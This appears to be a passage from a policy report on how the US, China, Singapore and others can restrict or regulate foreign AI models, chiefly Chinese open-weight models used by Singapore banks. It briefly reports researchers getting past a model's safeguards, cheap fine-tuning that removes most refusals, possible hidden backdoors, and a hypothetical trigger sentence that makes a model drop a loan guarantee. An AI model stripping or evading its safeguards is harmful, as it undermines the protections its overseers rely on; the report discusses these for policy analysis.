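In June 2024, the department used these rules to ban a company's products for the first time, those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) describes a case that took almost three years. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and the Commerce Department subpoenaed Kaspersky the following May. It gave Kaspersky its initial findings in October 2023, then considered and rejected the company's objections and proposed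 safeguards.

The determination gives three reasons for the ban. Kaspersky had to obey Russian law, including requests for help from the security services. Its software had deep access to customers' computers, which someone could use to collect sensitive data. Its engineers could also install malicious software or hold back updates needed to detect new viruses. The department did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of this. It considered whether Russia could use the products to harm the United States, and treated their quality as a separate matter.

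The order barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans from 20 July 2024 and from providing updates from 29 September. It also banned reselling Kaspersky's software or including it in other companies' products, because customers might not know they were using it. International Trade Insights reports that Kaspersky began to close its American business on the day the first ban took effect.

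The order did not forbid existing customers to keep using the software, and such a ban was unnecessary because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates. A downloaded copy of Qwen, however, works as well after two years without contact with Alibaba as on the first day, so an order that only cut off the supplier would leave the loan bank's tool running.

#### Whether the rules could reach weights

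The American rules are broad enough, at least on paper, to cover a downloaded model. eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* counts "installation" and "use" as transactions that the department can regulate, and end users as parties to them. Importing technology includes receiving it electronically. An American bank that downloaded Qwen and ran it on its own servers would therefore seem to fall under the department's authority, even if it paid nobody for the model.

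The underlying emergency-powers law could still be an obstacle for the department. It lets the president regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest" (Federal Register, 2024). That interest was easy to show for Kaspersky, because a Russian company owned the rights to the software and licensed it to customers. Alibaba also keeps its rights in Qwen and licenses the model to the public, so the department could reasonably argue that Alibaba has an interest too. But a company that has permanently allowed everyone to copy a file has much less of an interest left in each copy.

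The same law bars the president from regulating the import of information or informational materials. Two federal courts relied on this exception when they blocked orders against TikTok in 2020. A software company could argue that published weights are also information, and the government could answer that they are a working part of a machine, whatever form they arrive in. No court seems to have decided this question for AI models.

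The department has also used the rules to regulate a whole industry. In January 2025 it banned certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from internet-connected cars, starting with software in 2027 model-year cars. The ban exempted most open-source software, but not versions that a company had altered for its own products without sharing them. The department could write a different rule for AI, but the exemption suggests that it saw a practical difference between a supplier's product and code that anyone can copy.

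### The House chairmen's proposals

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going further. Their report compares Chinese open-weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telecoms companies kept buying after Congress's intelligence committee warned about it in 2012. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can download it once, rename it and put it in other products.

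According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the investigation found that Anysphere had built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. A search only for payments to China would have missed both companies.

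The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers what a product contains, and bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The American government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the infrastructure ban could affect some banks, depending on which functions Congress or a regulator considered sensitive.

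None of this is law. The report came from two chairmen and does not bind companies or the Commerce Department, though the department might be able to adopt some of the bans under its existing powers. American companies were free to use Chinese models in July 2026, according to a CNBC story that Slashdot relayed.

TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others asked the US government to preserve access to downloadable models. Anthropic did not sign it but also opposed a blanket ban, preferring controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it. Nvidia and Microsoft's position is unsurprising, since they profit when customers run open models on their chips and servers. Anthropic's opposition to a ban is more notable because it sells closed models that compete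 with the Chinese ones.

The Huawei comparison also makes models seem harder to remove than they are, since deleting a model doesn't require work on cell towers. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Finding every copy of a model is difficult, however, and the comparison is stronger there.

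### When there are only downloaded weights

Suppose the Frankfurt bank downloads Qwen3-32B and runs it on its own server. In a serious case, the AI Office could have Alibaba withdraw the model, and Alibaba could take the files off Hugging Face. But the bank and everyone else who had downloaded the model would still have their copies, and Qwen3's licence is irrevocable and lets them share it. The office could also ask Alibaba to strengthen the safeguards in the next version, but users can undo such work cheaply. The House report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, describes a test in which $4,400 of computing reduced the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

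DORA's oversight of suppliers would not apply, because nobody would be providing the bank with a service. The authorities might not know about the model, since the registers they use to find important suppliers record contracts. If 50 European banks downloaded the same weights, all 50 could have the same fault, and the registers would not show that they shared a model. The British regime has the same gap. In both places, the bank's regulator could still question the bank about its technology and order it to fix the problem.

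South Korea's science ministry would have no foreign service to suspend, because the model would be running on the bank's server. If Alibaba had a representative in South Korea, officials could ask it about the model. That might help them understand a fault, but it would not remove the model from the server.

The American approach is the only one of the five that could directly prohibit the bank from using the weights because of their origin, since it can bind the user instead of the supplier. It would also be slow. An investigation of Qwen3 begun on its release day and lasting as long as the Kaspersky case would not finish until early 2028, by which time many banks would have moved to a newer model. An order that named one version might miss its successors, while an order that covered everything derived from Qwen would require companies to know the ancestry of every model they used. The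 proposed bill of materials could help, provided vendors filled it in honestly.

A ban on use also doesn't stop people who are already breaking the law. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models at those banks would not have protected them from that attacker.

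## How do foreign governments and trade agreements limit Singapore's choices?

The American and Chinese governments can affect which models Singapore's banks use because each has power over the developers on its territory. The United States cut foreigners off from two leading models for 18 days in June 2026, and in October China began requiring companies to register some exports of AI technology. Trade agreements make it hard for Singapore to defend a ban on one country's models, but they leave it considerable freedom to adopt a rule that treats all models alike.

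### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The ban included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

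The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country. The department can send one of these letters without first writing a general regulation, so customers may get no warning. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

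The department acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) objected that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese developer.

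Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The order is no longer in force, but the department could send a similar letter to Anthropic or another developer at any time. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's "recurring flip-flopping" and noted that the ban had covered cyber defenders in partner countries.

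A week after the order ended, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the government would secure access to frontier models against further American restrictions. MDDI (2026) replied that such models helped with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses were a small part of demand and capable models were already available for most others. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and said that Singapore would "diversify and maintain access" through partnerships with several providers. Tiong also asked how large a lag behind the frontier Singapore could tolerate, but the ministry gave no figure.

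The answer is realistic, because Singapore cannot overrule the US Commerce Department and a bank does not need the world's best model to draft a loan agreement. But a partnership with a second American company gives little protection against the US government.

### What a bank loses when access stops

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, which was early Saturday morning in Singapore. If the loan bank had built its drafting tool on Fable, its officers would have found on Monday that the tool had stopped working. MAS could have questioned the bank about its contingency plan, but no MAS order could have restored the model.

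Buying Fable through a cloud company would not have helped, because Anthropic still had to restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms after the order ended, and it promised only to do so as quickly as possible. Loan officers could have gone back to templates for a few weeks, but a bank that needed Fable to process payments would have had a much more serious problem, because 18 days far exceeds MAS's four-hour limit on downtime for critical systems.

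Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, so the bank could have switched to one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check their validation procedures, data restrictions and sector rules before switching. It also advises them to look for indirect connections, such as a vendor's product that automatically adopts the newest model. A bank could otherwise be unaware that it depends on Fable until something breaks.

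The bank may be using a second model even during normal operation. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Most loan agreements would not trigger these safeguards, but a bank that uses Fable to check its software should test both models.

If the bank had downloaded a model's weights, the order would not have interrupted its work. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This applies to Google's Gemma as well as to Qwen. A government could still stop the developer from releasing the next version or a correction. The bank's copy would then gradually fall behind, but the bank would have months or years to replace it.

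A bank that runs open weights on a cloud company's machines is also fairly safe, because it could move the same weights to another host if the company had to stop hosting the model. The bank would need to check the new set-up, but most of its earlier test results would still be useful.

### Chinese law and a Singapore inquiry

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. If the loan bank subscribes to a model hosted in Hangzhou, the intelligence services could ask the supplier for borrowers' details, and the supplier might not be free to tell the bank. The law's reach over data that a Chinese company's subsidiary holds in Singapore is less clear, but the services could pressure the parent company if its engineers can access that data.

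American officials have accused DeepSeek of sharing users' information with the Chinese authorities, but they have not published evidence that outsiders can check. There is no known case of China using the law to obtain a Singapore bank's customer data through an AI model, though this is only mildly reassuring because the law requires secrecy. American law creates a similar risk. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Singapore. A court normally has to approve the warrant, which is an important safeguard, but a Singapore borrower may never learn that the warrant exists.

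These laws matter much less if the bank runs Qwen on its own servers. The Chinese government could still, in theory, press a developer to put something harmful into a future model, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

#### Giving information to MAS

Other Chinese laws could stop a developer from answering Singapore's questions. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China need official approval before they give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (about US$700,000). The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data.

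If MAS asked Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou for the training records that might explain the missing clause, Alibaba could reply that it needed Beijing's permission. Alibaba might say this even if MAS considered the request routine, because the Data Security Law does not define a law enforcement body precisely. MAS would have a better chance if it asked through China's financial regulators. The bank could also ask Alibaba for test results as an ordinary customer, before any investigation began.

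China has recently used another law against foreign investigators. In August 2026 its justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in how it sought information from Chinese entities while investigating the online retailer JD.com. The finding appears in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin on trade measures from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen government centre. The EU was enforcing its law on foreign subsidies, not AI, and a request from MAS might be much narrower. Still, a Chinese developer that receives a compulsory demand from abroad now has reason to consult its own government before answering.

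#### Export controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They took comments until 15 November, and the final list may differ from the draft. Under a temporary rule that took effect immediately and lasts until the new list is in force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The government can then see who is receiving the technology, for what purpose and at what price.

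China's draft revision of its catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export does not cover technology already made public through open-source release, so it should not affect copies of Qwen3 that banks already have. New releases will be subject to the controls if they contain listed technology. A commerce ministry spokesperson said open-source releases would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company applied, according to the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

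The spokesperson also said that foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. The controls would apply if a developer installed the model on computers abroad, though a developer using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. The loan bank could therefore keep subscribing to a closed Alibaba model running in Hangzhou, but Alibaba might need a licence to install the same model in the bank's data centre, where borrowers' data would be safer. A joint project like Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 might also need a licence if Alibaba contributed unpublished restricted technology.

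The American order had the opposite effect, stopping hosted access while leaving published weights alone.

Companies appear to be using the Chinese registration system, and there is no known case of the government refusing an open-weight release. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a report from an account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. In August, before the draft appeared, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them. The draft favours openness for now, but a Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), warned that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply. Withdrawing an automatic licence is also easier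 than introducing a licence requirement where none exists.

### The trade rules that apply

Singapore has promised in trade agreements not to treat its partners' services unfairly. Only governments can enforce most of these promises, so China could bring a case against Singapore but Alibaba could not. The agreements have different members.

| Agreement | Binds Singapore and China to each other? | Most relevant rule |
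|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), part of the World Trade Organization | Yes | Equal treatment of services from different members |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) | Yes | Services and data rules; only a commitment to discuss source code |
| China–Singapore Free Trade Agreement | Yes | Access and equal treatment in services, with listed exceptions |
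| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | No; China applied in 2021 | Limits on demanding source code |
| Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea | No | Limits on demanding source code, with exceptions for regulators |

The most important rule for a ban is the GATS duty of most-favoured-nation treatment. Singapore must treat services and suppliers from any WTO member at least as well as similar ones from any other country. It must also treat foreign suppliers at least as well as its own, but only in sectors it has agreed to open.

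The GATS annex on financial services gives financial regulators a generous exception. A government may take measures for prudential reasons, such as protecting depositors or the stability of the financial system, even if they would otherwise break the agreement, but it must not use them to avoid its commitments. In a dispute between Panama and Argentina, a panel required a rational connection between the measure and the prudential reason given for it.

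In the same dispute, Argentina had treated services from some countries less favourably because those countries did not exchange tax information with it. In 2016 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of discrimination, because the panel had presumed that the services were alike without establishing that Argentina distinguished between them only by origin. MAS could therefore better defend treating suppliers differently if it distinguished between them by whether it could get the information it needed, instead of by nationality.

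The GATS also has an exception for essential security, but it is narrow. Outside military supplies and nuclear materials, it mainly covers action in wartime or another emergency in international relations. A 2019 panel, ruling on almost identical words in the agreement on goods, held that a government cannot create such an emergency just by declaring one. Singapore has normal relations with China, so it would struggle to meet this test. RCEP's exception is wider and mentions critical public infrastructure, but it would not excuse a breach of the GATS.

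The free trade agreement between Singapore and the United States, by contrast, lets each side take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security, so Singapore would have had little chance of using it to overturn the order against Anthropic.

#### Source code

The CPTPP bars a government from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling or using it, though it exempts software for critical infrastructure. Singapore's agreements with Australia and Britain have similar bans, but let a regulator obtain code for an investigation or inspection if the regulator protects the code from disclosure.

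These clauses would rarely obstruct an inquiry into the models Singapore's banks are likely to use. China and the United States are not in the CPTPP, and Singapore's 2004 trade agreement with the United States has no such clause. The clauses mostly protect developers from countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. A model's weights are also unlikely to count as source code, since nobody wrote them line by line. Test results and a description of the training data almost certainly do not count as source code.

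### A testing rule and a ban

MAS could issue a Notice that requires a bank to test any AI model before using it in high-impact work. The loan bank would have to test the drafting tool in every language its officers use, record the exact version and keep the results for inspectors. Such a Notice would make part of MAS's existing Guidelines legally binding.

This rule should be easy to defend because it applies equally to Qwen, GPT and a model trained in Singapore, and is obviously connected to protecting borrowers and banks. If Qwen failed and GPT passed, the bank would have to reject Qwen for that task, but the reason would be its results.

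A testing rule could still cause trouble if MAS insisted on seeing the developer's training records. Chinese developers might be unable to comply without Beijing's approval, and China could argue that a neutral rule discriminated in practice. MAS could avoid this by accepting the bank's own tests as an alternative, which would also help American developers that keep their training data secret.

If MAS forbade banks to use any model whose original developer is Chinese, the ban would very probably breach most-favoured-nation treatment for hosted models, because Singapore would be excluding a Chinese service while allowing similar American and French ones. China's legal position is weaker for downloaded weights, because it is unclear whether Alibaba supplies a service under the GATS by publishing a file for free. But China could complain on behalf of Chinese cloud companies that host the file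 for customers.

Singapore would then need an exception. It could argue that borrowers' data might reach the Chinese government. That is a plausible prudential reason to restrict a service hosted in Hangzhou, but not to ban weights that run inside the bank. It could also point to the risk of hidden faults in the weights, but American models carry that risk too. Singapore might still win if it had specific intelligence about Chinese models, though it might not want to show it to a panel.

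China could realistically bring the case, because Singapore and China have both joined an interim arrangement that replaces the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019. China could also retaliate informally, for instance by making it harder for Singapore's banks to get licences there.

A middle option would bar the use of any hosted service whose supplier cannot keep borrowers' data from a foreign government. This would address the worry about data directly without naming a country. But if MAS applied the rule consistently, the CLOUD Act could also raise doubts about whether some American services comply, unless the bank encrypted the data and kept the key.

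### Should a model's origin count as a risk?

The best argument for considering a model's origin is that a developer's relationship with its government can matter a great deal, and tests don't reveal it. A bank can count how often Qwen omits a clause, but it can't measure the chance that the Chinese government will block a correction or that the US government will cut off access to Fable. Tests may also miss a deliberate backdoor, so a cautious bank could reasonably prefer a developer whose government is less likely to want one, particularly for work where a hidden fault would be disastrous.

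A model's country of origin is also easy to check if the vendor is honest about it. A small insurer cannot study every developer's ownership and legal duties, so it might welcome a list of countries that need extra scrutiny. If most banks used models from the same country, a decision by that country's government could affect all of them, even if no bank depended on a single supplier.

How a bank uses a model is a better guide to its risk than the country the model comes from. A Chinese model running on the bank's own server exposes less customer data than a subscription to an American one. A blanket rule against Chinese models would also treat a coding assistant whose work engineers check the same as an agent that can send money. It could even make banks less careful with models from approved countries, which may make the same errors, such as omitting a clause.

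Dependence on American suppliers is another reason not to exclude Chinese models. The United States provides the clearest known case of a foreign government cutting off Singapore's users from a leading model, and similar orders could deprive a bank of more than one American service even if it had spread its work across several. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June order may be an early sign of governments treating AI development as a security matter. Chinese open-weight models give banks an alternative that no foreign government can switch off remotely. Relying only on China would also be a mistake, because its new controls could slow or stop future releases.

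It therefore makes sense for a bank to treat a model's origin as one risk among several, and to ask what a particular government could do to the service it uses. With a hosted model, the bank would ask who could read the data or stop the service. With downloaded weights, it would mainly ask whether the file is authentic, how well it performs and whether the bank could manage without future versions. This is close to what MAS already expects when a bank outsources work abroad.

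A bank that used Fable in June 2026 could have continued drafting loans through the shutdown if it had kept a tested copy of Qwen on its own server. A copy of Gemma would also have worked, so the bank did not need a Chinese model. But if the best open-weight models come from China, as NCS's Edward Chen said that summer, a ban on Chinese models would leave Singapore's banks with weaker fallbacks.

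## What powers are missing, and who should hold them?

MAS has nearly all the powers it needs over banks. But Singapore has no quick way to find out that several firms share a faulty model, and no general power over firms outside finance that use one. No one in Singapore can force a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco to explain a fault, and a new law would change that only for developers with business or assets to lose in Singapore.

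### A hypothetical case: three banks and one model

The following case is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Qwen has the defect it describes.

Three banks in Singapore use versions of Qwen3-32B to draft loan agreements for small companies. Bank A downloaded the weights and trained its copy a little further on old agreements. Bank B runs the original weights on a cloud company's machines in Singapore. Bank C uses contract software that a local vendor built on a derivative of Qwen without telling the bank.

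While testing its tool, Bank A finds that an ordinary sentence about a company's change of name makes the model leave out the personal guarantee, a director's promise to repay the loan if the company can't. A bank might not notice the omission until a borrower defaulted. Bank A can't yet tell whether the fault came from Alibaba's training or its own training, so it doesn't know whether other users of Qwen have the same fault.

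| Step | At the three banks | At the vendor's customers outside finance |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an authority | Uncertain | Missing |
| Finding other users | Covered for Bank B, uncertain for Bank C | Missing |
| Compelling tests | Covered for the banks, uncertain for the vendor | Missing in most sectors |
| Ordering a stop | Covered | Missing in most sectors |
| Reaching the developer | Missing | Missing |

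MAS requires banks to report serious incidents within an hour, but that rule hardly fits a drafting tool that failed a test before any borrower signed a bad agreement. Bank A would probably tell MAS anyway, because inspectors may eventually read the test results. But nothing appears to oblige the bank to tell other banks, the AI Safety Institute or Alibaba, and it may not want competitors to know that its tool is faulty.

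Banks do share some information of this kind. Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the association was helping its members share intelligence and coordinate defences. The taskforce it later formed with MAS has a similar purpose. MAS and ABS (2026) named members from the three large local banks, the stock exchange, the payments network NETS and Banking Computer Services, but no foreign bank or insurer. The taskforce concentrates on cyberattacks, so its stated work does not cover a model that omits a guarantee without an attacker's help.

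Once MAS knows of the defect, it can ask all banks whether they use Qwen. Bank B could answer within hours. Bank C would say no in good faith, because it knows only the name of its vendor. MAS expects banks to have inventories of their AI from October 2027, but an inventory will help here only if it records the base model inside each product. Louis Chua raised a similar question in Parliament in May 2026, asking whether the government knew of any Singapore banks with access to Anthropic's Mythos. MDDI (2026) referred him to a reply from the previous day and named no banks.

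MAS could then direct Banks B and C to repeat Bank A's test. The institute could download the original Qwen and try the sentence the same afternoon. If the original also dropped the guarantee, Bank A's further training would not be the cause. But the institute could not demand the vendor's derivative, and MAS could get it only if Bank C's contract allowed that. Secrecy need not prevent the institute from helping, because Bank A could agree to share a description of the fault and invented loan files containing no customer details.

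MAS could order all three banks to stop using their tools. But the vendor also sells its software to law firms and property companies, which MAS does not supervise, and their regulators may never hear of the defect. CSA's power to act would be doubtful unless the defect threatened the security of a computer.

Alibaba might answer a question about the defect, since it has an interest in fixing its models. But neither MAS nor the institute could compel Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou to search their training records. If Alibaba published a corrected version, only the users who installed it would benefit.

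### A ladder of powers

Seven powers, ranging from mild to severe, would deal with these steps, and the table gives possible terms for each. Orders that place a greater burden on firms should require stronger evidence. MAS already has many of these powers over banks, so the terms matter most for new rules and for bodies that now lack such powers.

| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Appeal | Main cost | Effect on open weights |
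|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of model use and defects | Use in important work, or a defect that others may share | None for use; reasonable suspicion for a defect | Request to narrow the duty | Staff time and false alarms | Works, because the user reports |
| Demanding information | A reported defect or a review of shared dependence | Relevance to the inquiry | Objection over trade secrets or excessive scope | Searching records | Works on users and vendors, rarely on developers |
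| Compelling access and tests | Signs of a serious defect | Reasonable suspicion, stated in writing | Quick review, then the courts | Computing, lawyers' time and protection of data | Works on any copy in Singapore |
| Setting conditions | A fault that safeguards can control | More likely than not | Appeal while the condition stays in force | Slower work and extra checks | Works on the user |
| Supervising a critical supplier | Many firms depend on a supplier that is hard to replace | Evidence of dependence; no fault needed | Appeal against designation | Permanent specialist staff | Reaches a host or vendor only |
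| Temporary suspension | Serious harm is likely before tests finish | Reasonable grounds to believe this | Decision within days, and automatic expiry | Interrupted work | Stops use but leaves the copies |
| Exclusion from the sector | A grave fault that no condition can control | Strong evidence that a second laboratory has reproduced | Full hearing outside the regulator | Replacement at every firm, and possible trade disputes | Binds supervised firms; derivatives are hard to trace |

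The power to require reports is the least burdensome of these powers and probably the most useful, because MAS can't use the others on a defect it hasn't heard of. Bank A should have to report once it suspects that the fault is in weights other firms may use, even if nobody has lost money. The report should be confidential, because a dishonest director who learned the sentence could add it to a loan application and escape the guarantee. MAS would also have to be lenient with banks that report promptly, or banks would have a reason to test less.

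In its reply to MAS's draft, the industry group ASIFMA warned that a register with full details of every use of AI would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting new tools. It asked for full entries only for higher-risk uses, and noted that the draft didn't say whether several agents running on one system needed separate entries. MAS could limit full entries to higher-risk uses, let one entry cover all the agents that run on the same base model, and still find shared models, as long as every entry gave the base model and its version.

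MAS would need to question the vendor to find out which base model Bank C is using. A short law could require vendors that sell AI software to businesses in Singapore to tell their customers, and any regulator that asks, which base model the software uses. A foreign vendor might ignore the law, but MAS could then tell banks not to buy from it.

No one needs a power to compel access to the original Qwen, because anyone can download it. Such a power would be useful for Bank A's retrained copy, and for the vendor's derivative if the vendor keeps it in Singapore. A copy trained on old loan files may have memorised borrowers' details, so whoever tests it should have a legal duty of secrecy similar to MAS's.

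If the tests find the same fault at all three banks, MAS could let them keep using their tools provided that ordinary software checks every draft for the guarantee or lawyers write the guarantees by hand. ASIFMA had asked when MAS would expect a kill switch, which disables a system immediately, and when a lesser control would do, such as limiting the number of requests or sending the work to a fallback system. Lesser controls are usually enough for a drafting tool, but an agent that sends binding offers to borrowers needs a kill switch. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than they would give an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Alvin Tan, a minister of state, said separately that Singapore wanted guardrails in finance but that they must be proportionate to the risk.

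Singapore does not seem to have an equivalent of Britain's regime for supervising critical suppliers to the financial sector. Such a regime could help if many banks ran their models on the same cloud company's machines, as Bank B does, or bought the same vendor's software. It would not help with Bank A, which has no supplier.

A temporary suspension has a local precedent in the Protection from Scams Act 2025. Lim explains in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that the police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts for a limited time if there is reason to believe the person may send money to a scammer. The police don't have to prove fraud first, and an order lasts up to 30 days unless they extend it. A regulator could suspend a model in the same way while the institute tests it. The order should cover only a specified task, since a bank might also use Qwen to screen payments, and stopping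 that without warning could do more harm than a missing guarantee.

Excluding a model from the whole sector needs much stronger evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that restricting open models would need "a high standard of evidence". Before MAS excludes a model, a second laboratory should at least reproduce the fault, and MAS should explain why conditions would not be enough. The order should specify the fault and the affected versions instead of naming a country. A bank could then keep its tool by proving that its derivative model no longer had the fault.

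### The case against new powers

Singapore could reasonably decide to create no new powers. In the hypothetical case, all the loans come from banks that MAS licenses. MAS can question the banks, make them test their tools and order them to stop, all without learning why Qwen fails. A new power over Alibaba would be hard to enforce and would not protect borrowers any sooner.

MAS can also move quickly without new laws. A few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, MAS met the chief executives of major financial institutions to discuss attacks that use AI (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*). If MAS asked the same executives to check their copies of Qwen, few would refuse on the grounds that the request was informal. MAS can also punish several firms at once. Lim notes that it imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025,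 although those cases concerned controls on money laundering.

New powers would create extra work and could leave banks unsure whom to obey. ASIFMA has already complained that MAS's proposed assessment of AI would run in parallel with its existing rules on outsourcing and technology, and a second authority would probably make this worse. Parliament can also wait for a specific problem before adding powers, because it can legislate quickly. According to Lim, it passed a ban on deepfakes of election candidates in about five weeks in late 2024.

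The British government has taken a similar position. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether its AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In 2026 another member called voluntary commitments insufficient. Westminster Brief's record shows that the government again pointed to existing rules at the point of use, but also cited new powers over chatbots that no regulator had covered. Britain kept its general approach and legislated for a particular gap, much as Singapore did with deepfakes.

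#### Shared dependence

The usual reply is that MAS controls each bank but may not see what the banks have in common. Suppose each of the three banks used a different model, and each model independently had a 5% chance of showing a serious fault in a given year. The chance of all three having a fault in the same year would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If they all used the same weights and the fault was in those weights, the chance would be 5%, or 400 times as high.

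Developers train on much of the same text, so separate models may share faults, and further training may remove a fault from one copy of a shared model. Both possibilities reduce the difference in risk between sharing a model and using separate ones. Still, the three banks could each choose carefully and together create a risk that none of them could see.

This reply justifies a new rule more than a new power. MAS could probably use its existing powers to issue a Notice requiring institutions to record their base models and report serious defects. No public evidence shows how many institutions in Singapore share a model, so designing a large regime around the problem would be premature until the reports show how common it is.

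#### Firms outside finance

The case against new powers is weaker outside finance. If a law firm uses the vendor's software to prepare a guarantee for Bank C, the same fault can reach the bank through a firm that MAS does not license. The bank can ask its lawyers to check for the fault, but MAS cannot order the vendor to warn the law firm.

Banks want suppliers to take more responsibility. ASIFMA wrote that suppliers should stay accountable for whatever they control, and suggested they could provide certifications. The association was partly trying to reduce its members' duties, but it is right that a bank can't correct a model whose internals only the vendor can access. A duty on the vendor would also protect the vendor's customers in other sectors.

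Some AI tools in finance belong to the banks' customers. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reported that Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, warned consumers in November that there were too few safeguards to ensure that agents acted safely and followed users' instructions. MAS can tell banks how to handle automated logins, but it can't stop a borrower from using a particular agent by directing the bank.

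Lim points out that AI-enabled attacks from abroad are a harder problem, because there may be no firm in Singapore using the model and no obvious regulator. But a new AI regulator couldn't reach the attacker either, so these attacks are a better argument for strengthening cyber defences than for regulating the models that banks choose.

### Control by making safety measurable

Lim, who teaches law and computing at Singapore Management University, argues that Singapore can keep control of AI it doesn't own by making safety measurable. He calls this "sovereignty-by-assurance". Under this approach, the firm using a model in Singapore stays accountable wherever the model came from, and tests show whether the firm has done enough to make it safe. The government then doesn't need to own the model or require all data to stay in the country.

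In the hypothetical case, Bank A's discovery would become a standard test that any model from China, the United States or Singapore would have to pass before a bank used it to draft guarantees. This would give Singapore considerable control without Alibaba's help, and the collection of tests would improve each time somebody reported a new defect.

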